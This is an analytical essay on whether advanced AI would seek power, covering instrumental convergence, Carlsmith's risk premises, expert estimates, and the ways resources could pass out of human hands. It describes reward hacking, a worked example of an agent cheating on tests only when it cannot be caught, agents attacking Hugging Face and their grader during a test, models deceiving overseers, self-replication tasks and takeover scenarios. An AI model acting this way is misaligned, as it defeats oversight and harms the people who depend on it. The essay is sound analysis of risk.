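Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires picked at random, and asks what she would probably do. He first separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that resources would be useful to have, and that it would be rational to pursue them. Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail.

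He then proves that in any single choice between two acts, random desires favour each act equally often. Biases appear when there are more than two acts or when further choices follow. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over many outcomes, so it is seldom extreme. A certain act is more often the best option because its utility may be very high or very low. In one of his illustrations with three acts, her chances of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. In many decisions she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, because she judges the future by her present desires and would act on different ones if they changed.

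The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, as with the second door when it is free. Gallow shows that this differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to choose it. However, an option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, a person who has to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default result of creating superintelligence.

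The best reply depends on what counts as an outcome. Gallow lets Sia care about how she gets a result as well as the result itself. Calculating pi with a power station she has seized and calculating it without one are then separate outcomes, each with its own random value. Seizing the power station can't simply add to the outcomes she could already reach, because everything she does afterwards counts as a different outcome. In Tarsney's strongest results, different choices can lead to the same outcome, so a larger set of reachable outcomes can include the smaller one.

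Gallow rightly responds that real agents can care about such differences. But developers usually train systems to get results, and a system that cares about little else would find extra means useful. Which description fits depends on the system, and researchers have begun to test language models for signs of convergent behaviour. Gallow also calls for empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have, if any. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

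### How much is enough

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative. Promoting a goal seems to mean making success more probable, but using doing nothing as the comparison leads to odd results. If an applicant will get a job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing guarantees success, yet by this test it doesn't promote the goal because it can't be more likely to succeed than itself.

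Bostrom's argument then depends on what acquiring extreme resources is compared with. It would help with almost any goal if the alternative were having none, but few agents will ever have only those two choices. The comparison that would be alarming is with acquiring a moderate amount, and for many goals the extra resources make no difference. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin reaches the same conclusion from a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants, since an extra dollar doesn't make the world any more like one in which the buyer has gum.

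Defenders of Bostrom can answer that some goals have no natural end. A system calculating the digits of pi can always use more computing power. Sharadin responds that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended in this way. Sharadin also distinguishes having vast resources from trying to get them, which is harder than trying to get a moderate amount and can go wrong in worse ways.

The response about most possible goals is weaker if developers choose the goals. A company that tells an agent to raise profits has given it a goal with no obvious stopping point. The point about whether an agent would try to get more resources is stronger, because getting them again takes effort or carries risk. The gum buyer could use a little more money in case the shop raises its price, but the extra money would improve the chance of getting the gum so little that almost any effort or risk would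 outweigh the benefit.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

What an agent must give up to gain power matters less when the gain is very large. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than absolute power, whatever it wants, so the problem of ranking options does not arise there. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can achieve makes only a small change in its expected utility. On the scale used for the doors, an agent whose best outcome is worth 1 and whose current prospects are worth 0.4 would give up almost 0.6 in expected utility to gain nearly absolute power.

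An agent may still decline to seek more power or resources if it already expects to do well, or if seeking them would require great risks or sacrifices. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict little about AI systems in a world like today's. Even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and those who pursue it take great risks and give up other good things, such as a quiet private life. Convergence would predict much more if one system could get so far ahead that it had a good chance of controlling almost everything.

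An agent might also dislike power for its own sake. Tarsney argues that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it, so the overall tendency could still hold. He doesn't claim that real systems will have anything like random goals, and he allows that their values may make them reluctant to seek power or safe to trust with it.

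An agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody loses anything. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting a particular pizza only if the others can't prevent it.

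## Whether a system would take what people depend on

An AI system could find money and electricity useful and still leave people with everything they need. Concluding that it would take what they need requires several further steps. Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on such risks. The paper set out six premises and gave each a probability.

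### Six premises and their product

The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately the effects of gaining power over people.

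| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
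| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith can multiply the numbers because each is the probability that a premise is true, given that the premises above it are true. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now considers the first two premises settled, because companies already build agents and compete to sell them, would get about 10% by multiplying his other four figures. But those two premises may not be settled, because an agent can be very good at programming without meeting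 all of Carlsmith's conditions.

He gave the third premise a probability of only 40%, although he expected it to be very difficult to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any conditions. Developers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it and train hard against any power-seeking they observe. He also expected ordinary tests to reveal many problems before release, unless a system hid them.

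Carlsmith also gives the fifth premise 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He thinks people might still contain AI systems that stole money or seized infrastructure, then recall products and pass new laws. Nuclear accidents, for example, led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power. But AI abilities might grow too fast for people to learn from each failure, and cautious developers might fall behind reckless ones. A system could also behave well for years after its release, until detection posed little risk to it.

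Carlsmith puts little weight on the overall probability. It ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Adding premises also tends to lower the result, because people rarely give any premise a probability close to 100%. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. A disaster could also happen without all six premises being true, which would make the overall probability too low.

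### Useful, pursued, pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defence of Carlsmith's third and fourth premises relies on a much stronger claim than it establishes. He separates three claims:

1. *Goal realization*: certain things, such as money, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
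2. *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

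Gallow made a similar point about a billion dollars, but he was put off by the time and the risk of failure, whereas Thorstad wouldn't rob the bank because he has scruples. We can learn little about AI from this example alone, because the dispute is about whether an AI system would have scruples. Thorstad objects that people who predict catastrophe need to show that these scruples would be missing or very weak. He argues that the formal theorems about power don't show this, since they count possible goals without modelling how a system learns its goals.

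However, Carlsmith may not need the full third claim, which is about what a wide range of agents would probably do. His fourth premise requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power harmfully. If companies ran a million agents and one in ten thousand lacked scruples, there would be a hundred such agents. But those hundred would have to overcome people and perhaps the other agents, so the rarer such agents are, the harder the fifth premise is to defend.

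### How severe the misalignment must be

The most common argument that a system would lack scruples is that it would be misaligned. Thorstad replies that almost any system will be misaligned to some degree. He imagines one that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, a flaw that would hardly make it dangerous.

A system that was sure to succeed in disempowering people, and saw no other drawbacks, would go ahead if it gave more weight to what it would gain than to what people would lose. It might give far too little weight to their loss, which Thorstad calls *catastrophic underweighting*, or so much weight to its own gain that a feasible gain outweighs the harm, which he calls *rapid swamping*. A small error in either weight would change its decision only if the two were already close.

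Training can produce errors. *Mis-specified rewards* can lead to reward hacks. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. With *misgeneralised goals*, a system learns something that works in training but not elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible in a place where they were plentiful. In new surroundings, this led to deforestation.

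Thorstad accepts that errors like these will continue and that developers will miss some of them, but he denies that any known example is nearly as severe as a catastrophe would require. Many of the examples involve very simple agents, whereas a language model trains on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. He expects broader experience to make large errors rarer, much as it does in people.

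He is right about the scale, since the bucket example doesn't show that an AI system would cut off a city's electricity. The tree-chopping agent is more worrying than the tomato agent because it destroyed a resource by continuing to do what had worked before. A more capable agent would foresee the deforestation, but it would stop only if it cared about the trees or about anything that needed them.

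### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Russell imagines someone asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with only this aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused, on the grounds that its purpose would be to save lives and end suffering. Drawing on work by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, Thorstad concludes that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploit a badly stated goal.

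This is a good reply to the fear that a machine will take its instructions too literally. But a system can understand a norm without being motivated to follow it, just as a fraudster can explain why fraud is wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system programmed to try to lose at chess. Greater intelligence wouldn't lead it to try to win or to reduce poverty, even after it had learned what people mean by "good". GPT-4o's answer is better evidence of how it responds to a question about an outrageous plan than of what an agent would do halfway through a long task if a forbidden step would help it finish.

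Thorstad's defenders could answer that the chess program is a poor comparison, because its programmers fixed its goal separately from its knowledge, while developers train language models both to describe norms and to follow them. A model's understanding of norms and its tendency to follow them may therefore develop together. That is plausible where training rewards good conduct, but training can also reward breaking a norm.

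Suppose an agent can solve a programming task honestly 60% of the time, or cheat on the automatic test and escape detection 90% of the time. If a pass earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, honesty earns 0.6 on average and cheating earns 0.9, so training strengthens the cheating. Developers could reverse this by deducting more than 3 points for each cheat they catch. But the agent would then score even higher by cheating only when nobody could catch it. A good understanding of what its developers object to would help it recognize those cases.

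During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Amodei, quoted in The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated them. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, also cite experiments in which language models deceived the people overseeing them.

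Thorstad can accept this evidence, since none of these systems tried to disempower humanity. But the evidence weakens his appeal to moral understanding, because language models of the same general kind can explain why such conduct is wrong. It supports Carlsmith's third premise more than his fifth, because it shows that developers can release systems that break rules they understand, but it doesn't show how far those systems would go.

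### Harm without a drive to dominate

LeCun objects that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate or to survive. Humans have an urge to compete for rank because they evolved as social animals, and machines have no such history. If he is right, comparisons with conquerors and tyrants are misleading, because those people's desires came from human evolution rather than from their intelligence.

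Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such an urge. A system could harm people without hating them if they threatened to interrupt its work or competed with it for resources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's more extreme version, in which people are made of useful resources and depend on many more. If a data centre and a hospital need the same limited electricity supply, the system running the data centre could leave the hospital without power by putting its own task first.

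LeCun's objection still has some force, because anyone who predicts domination has to explain what goal would make it worthwhile and why developers would give a system that goal or fail to notice it. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that part of the answer is how people treat AI systems. A system that wants to survive has more reason to take drastic action if people constantly delete and replace AI systems, take what they produce and frustrate most of their goals.

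The risk from this source depends on how likely a system is to seek power, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely catastrophe is if both happen. The argument Cappelen and colleagues make only requires this risk to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. They give no reason to think that every capable system would rebel, and developers could reduce this part of the risk by changing how they treat their systems.

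### Goals that need little

Many goals, like that of Sharadin's gum buyer, require few resources. A system with such a goal deprives people of something they need only if it takes more than they can spare. If a region generates 100 units of electricity and people need 80 of them, a system that takes only 15 leaves them enough.

But ten such systems would together want 150 units, so modest goals can add up to a shortage. Carlsmith's fifth premise allows for this because it concerns the combined effect of power-seeking by many systems. Ordinary prices or rationing might solve the problem if the systems respected them, since a shortage by itself doesn't lead anyone to break the rules.

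A system with a modest goal might also seek extra resources to protect itself from interference, but trying to get them could provoke that interference. Carlsmith also considers how far ahead a system's goals extend. An agent that cares only about finishing today's task gains little from power that takes years to acquire. The danger is greater with systems that have distant or open-ended goals. The objection is a reason to think each system is less likely to cause a catastrophe, but its strength depends on how many systems with such goals developers build.

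### Trade or conflict

Even a system that always wants more might prefer to buy what it needs, because people have things to sell and a fight could destroy what both sides want. The philosopher Rory Svarc compares AI systems and people to countries, which often have conflicting goals but don't inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only if each can do serious damage to the other. People might not be able to deter a vastly more powerful AI system.

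A simple bargaining model shows how much this matters. Suppose a system and humanity could fight over all the world's resources. Let w be the chance that the system would win everything, and c the cost of the fight to the system, as a share of the total. If it values each share equally, fighting is worth w − c to it, so it should accept any peaceful division that gives it at least that much. People can then keep at most

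1 − (w − c) = 1 − w + c

If the sides are evenly matched and the system would use up 20% of the total in a fight, people can keep up to 70%. If the system would win 99 times in 100 and use up only 2%, they can keep only 3%. The system does better by trading than by fighting in both cases, but in the second, trade may not leave people enough to live on. At present, any AI system would lose a great deal by fighting, because people run the power stations and make the chips it relies on. Carlsmith also considers it an advantage for humans that people built the world's infrastructure for their own use.

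The calculation assumes both sides will keep the agreement. Carlsmith doubts they would if the system had long-term goals and had already gained power in ways people couldn't reverse. The system would have reason to keep increasing its power, and each gain would raise w and weaken people's position in the next negotiation. He calls this situation quite dire, even if people had not lost power entirely.

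The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises the possibility that competition with AI would leave people alive but badly off. Cappelen and colleagues wonder why a system willing to reduce people to subsistence would stop there. It might stop because people fight hardest for what they can't live without, which would make those resources the most difficult to take. This would give people some protection against extinction but wouldn't do much to keep them out of poverty.

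People's prospects might be better if there were several powerful AI systems. Suppose each has a chance q of being aligned. If a single system dominates, people get everything with probability q and otherwise nothing. If there are many systems and they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones end up with roughly a fraction q of the resources, which they use to people's benefit. Someone who would rather have half the world for certain than toss a coin for all of it should prefer many systems. But Cappelen and colleagues point out that the systems might fight instead, or a few misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity despite the others. Aligned systems might also be less capable than their rivals, which would give them a smaller share.

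### What expert probabilities measure

Many AI researchers take the possibility of disaster seriously, though few of their estimates concern the argument above. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest round of the survey, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article published by Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

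*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the corresponding figures for 2023, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to give round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received responses from about 10%. Staff at frontier developers were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to build its list. For the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but the more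 worried people within each group may still have been more likely to reply.

The question also covers far more than an AI system taking resources. A respondent who feared only that terrorists would use AI to make a virus could give a high number and still reject Carlsmith's fourth premise.

The personal estimates reported in the news also concern different events. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The Straits Times reports that Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which need not mean that everyone dies. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google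 DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 10% (median) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | No date reported |
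| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | No date reported |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

A looser definition of catastrophe can make it look much more likely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

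Wording has a large effect on forecasts, even when two questions seem nearly the same. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked when AI could automate every occupation, the date was 2098.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. Carlsmith admits that the people he most often discusses these issues with are heavily selected for being worried about them.

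Nobody can check whether these people are good at making such estimates. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can compare hundreds of similar forecasts with what happened. No comparable record exists for human extinction, and knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone an expert in predicting how societies will respond to them. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.

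People may agree on a number only because they have heard one another's estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the answers varied much less than those of human experts, probably because the models were repeating their training data, which includes published polls. People can also give the same number for opposite reasons. One person who says 10% may think that AI systems will almost certainly seek power but that people will nearly always stop them. Another may think that AI systems will rarely seek power but that nobody could stop one that did.

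## How resources could pass out of human hands

An AI system could take money, electricity or computing power without permission, as in most stories about an AI takeover. It could also trick or persuade the owners into handing them over. People might put the system in charge of these resources to save money, or firms that run on AI might be able to outbid everyone else for them.

| Route | Who decides | What people would lose | Whether they could reverse it |
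|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised seizure | The AI system, against the owner's will | Use of the machines, accounts or infrastructure | Yes, if they can find every copy and manage without the system |
| Deception or persuasion | The owner, under the system's influence | Money, access or permissions | Often, if they find out in time |
| Delegation | A manager or official who expects to benefit | Skills, staff and a practical say in how things run | Yes at first, but the cost tends to rise |
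| Being outbid | Nobody in particular, since each seller takes the best offer | Access to things they could once afford | Yes, through taxes, rationing or law, while they still hold political power |

In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes a system that bends the rules to finish its task and arranges to run on hardware outside its developer's control, so the developer can no longer unplug it. The system might pay for the hardware itself, or someone else might pay without knowing the system is there.

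### What a seizure would require

To take vital resources and keep them, a system would need several things:

- computing power that its developer cannot cut off
- money, or another way to get goods and services
- persistence, so that it keeps running after people delete some copies
- a physical supply of electricity, cooling and spare parts, and someone to do repairs
- resistance to shutdown by whoever owns the machines or supplies their power

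The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tasks called *RepliBench* to test some of the abilities involved. The tasks cover getting resources, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, copying the model onto new computers and staying there for long periods. The first five models AISI tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the tasks. For example, they could rent cloud servers but had trouble with the identity checks that financial services require.

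The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 groups of tasks over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the tests take place in controlled, simplified environments. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being told. The results are more than a year old, so they probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

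A model that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks can have a much lower chance of completing the whole process. If replication had four stages, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 75%, but a failed attempt may alert defenders and make the next one harder. The stages also differ in difficulty. AISI found that models were best at getting computing power and money, and weaker at copying themselves and keeping their access.

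Physical supplies look like the hardest resource for an AI system to secure. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Hürriyet Daily News that the most capable models need massive data centres just to run, and that few places in the world could host them. A stolen copy would therefore have few places to hide, and the owner of each one pays for the electricity and might notice the extra use. Even a system that stayed hidden would depend on people to generate its power and replace its broken chips. But the AI Security Institute notes that the cost of developing a system with any given level of ability has fallen quickly. If the amount of hardware needed to run one falls too, many more places could host it.

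### The forecast of an internet takeover

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he feared a swarm, a large group of AI agents working together, might be able to seize the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. The agents he feared would be as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. They might hold the internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one attacker's control, and he thought the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

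Amodei was describing what a swarm could become able to do, not predicting that one will do it. His window runs from about March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right. The damage he describes would count as a bounded loss of control on Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, far short of extinction.

Many security specialists rejected the claim that AI could take over the entire internet. Vishal Misra of Columbia University, quoted in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, points out that the internet is made up of many separate networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers running different operating systems. It has no central switch, and its design can survive the loss of any part. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover nearly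 impossible and expensive. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice, which Amodei had not explained in detail.

But the software that runs on those networks is much less varied. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, told Sabin that a swarm could cause billions of dollars in damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers. The 2024 failure was an accident that nobody was trying to prolong, so it shows how far damage can spread but not that an attacker could keep control.

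Computing power is another limit. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its machines, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and chips. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can watch them and cut them off. If they use a model that anyone can download, somebody still has to pay for the computing.

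Lee's argument applies best to criminals who have to pay for their own computing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already running in their developer's test, with some safeguards switched off, so the cost of computing did not limit them. The developer could stop them only once it knew what they were doing.

Several of Amodei's critics still expect serious harm. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster", and he worries more about an industrial accident. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that agents could paralyse the internet but thinks they could cut off a region by hacking a power station. A company like Google can strengthen its defences quickly, while a school, hospital or water plant may take years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes legislation and expects well-built AI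 systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

The critics are probably right to doubt that a swarm could take over the entire internet. Amodei's figure for the damage is easier to believe, because an attack could cause very large losses without reaching most networks.

### Getting people to hand things over

A system that cannot break into a power station might persuade someone who works there to let it in. Marcus suggests that an AI system could impersonate people and issue false commands. Deception is therefore a way around some of the physical obstacles to seizing resources, because people already run the equipment a system would need. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that in one AISI test, an agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but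 the maintainer refused.

Courts in many countries let fraud victims cancel the deal, though that helps little if the money has gone or the victim never finds out. The law offers less protection against persuasion without lies. If an AI system honestly convinces a pension fund to put all its money into data centres, the trustees have made a legal choice, even if they would have chosen differently after hearing from someone else. People could reverse the decision only by getting the trustees to change their minds and finding a buyer for the assets.

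### Handing over control because it pays

People also hand over control without being tricked, because an AI system does the work better or more cheaply. AISI reports that organisations increasingly build agents into critical infrastructure and trust them with tasks such as transferring valuable assets. The owner usually keeps the legal right to take the task back, but doing so may become too expensive.

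Suppose a system saves a hospital group $10 million a year by managing its supplies. After one year, rebuilding the old team would cost $5 million. After ten years, when the experienced staff have retired and nobody has trained replacements, it would cost $80 million. Managers who plan five years ahead would also count the $50 million of savings they would give up, so going back would cost them $55 million after one year and $130 million after ten. The system would therefore have to look more than twice as harmful after ten years as after one before they would get rid of it.

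A hospital group that relies on AI in place of experienced staff can still hire such people from its competitors, unless the competitors have all done the same. Each group may have decided sensibly, but together their decisions leave none of them with experienced people to hire.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger begins when these no longer give people a realistic way to take back control. A hospital that still trains some staff and practises working without the system for a week each year is in a much better position than one that only has a cancellation clause in its contract.

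### Losing influence through the market

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a broader version of this process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI systems filled most of these roles, people could still vote and shop, but institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want.

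Losses in one area could also worsen losses in the others. Firms that earned more by replacing workers could spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws could make it easier to replace the remaining workers. In the end, even if no AI system broke a rule or sought power, people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", as Chin and colleagues quote from the paper.

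Firms run by AI could outbid people for resources such as electricity. Suppose everyone pays the same price for electricity, so each group's share of the supply equals its share of total spending. If households spend $100 million and firms run by AI spend $25 million, households get 80% of the supply. If the firms' spending rises to $200 million and households' spending stays the same, households get a third.

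| | Total supply | Households' share | Households' electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 units | 80% | 80 units |
| After the firms spend more, with the same supply | 100 units | 33% | 33 units |
| After the firms spend more, with three times the supply | 300 units | 33% | 100 units |

In the last row, households have more electricity than at first, but a much smaller share. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and this loss is purely relative. It could still matter politically if influence depends on spending. In the middle row, households may be unable to heat their homes. The difference depends on whether supply grows, so the speed at which people can build power stations matters a great deal.

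In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In *disenfranchisement*, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. A seizure of resources by AI systems could lead to all three. Being outbid for resources leads most directly to incapacitation, and large-scale delegation to AI systems could lead to disenfranchisement even while everyone stayed comfortable.

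### Electricity as a test case

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption, and projects that they will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, or just under 3%. Steady growth between those figures would put their consumption in 2026 at roughly 550 terawatt-hours, a little under 2%. Only part of this is for AI, since data centres also handle email, video and banking.

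The IEA's figures imply that everyone else would also have more electricity in 2030, over 3,000 terawatt-hours more than in 2024. Globally, therefore, the projection looks more like the last row of the table above than the middle one.

Local effects can be much larger, because data centres cluster where land, network connections and tax rules are favourable. In Ireland they already use more than a fifth of metered electricity, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. The IEA expects data centres to account for nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030.

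All of this demand comes from human firms. People own them, managers decide to build the data centres, and customers pay for the services. If a data centre raises a nearby family's electricity bill, the family bears an external cost, but it has lost out to other people rather than to an AI system. Governments can also still refuse, as the Irish authorities did in the early 2020s when they largely stopped approving new grid connections for data centres around Dublin.

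Data centres' use of electricity would count as dispossession by AI only if people lost the practical ability to decide how much the machines get and went short of something they need. People could lose that control if AI systems bought power for purposes that no owner had set or could cancel. They could also lose it if owners and regulators kept their legal authority but could not use it without shutting down hospitals and banks that depend on the data centres. The data centres' share of electricity consumption is a poor measure of either condition. It would be more useful to know whether a regulator can still turn off a large data centre.

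### Objections from power, time, matter and law

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have changed little in thousands of years, yet tools and institutions have made people far more powerful. In their view, a more intelligent AI system would likewise gain power only if it had access to tools and institutions, and people can limit that access. The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports their argument. Misra told Hürriyet Daily News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax.

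This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone would let a system take whatever it wanted. It is weaker against the risk from delegation, where people give the system power on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations will demand a record of reliable work before they trust a system with anything important. Many will, but a good record in ordinary conditions doesn't show how a system will behave in a crisis, or once it has enough power that nobody can punish it.

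They also expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Organisations will have to make similar changes to use AI well, and rules slow adoption further wherever mistakes could kill someone. If they are right, governments will have time to notice problems and respond, and Amodei's 6 to 12 months looks less plausible for anything that depends on wide adoption. But a cyberattack does not depend on wide adoption, and gradual disempowerment could happen slowly. Extra time helps only if people use it to keep alternatives available, which the hospital managers above failed to do in ten years.

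Physical bottlenecks are a stronger protection against seizure. According to CBS News, Thickstun thinks agents would somehow have to obtain scarce chips, whose export governments restrict, and would need human help to greatly increase their computing power, though people sell that help every day. Bottlenecks can also make it worse to be outbid, because when supply cannot grow, a buyer with more money leaves less for everyone else.

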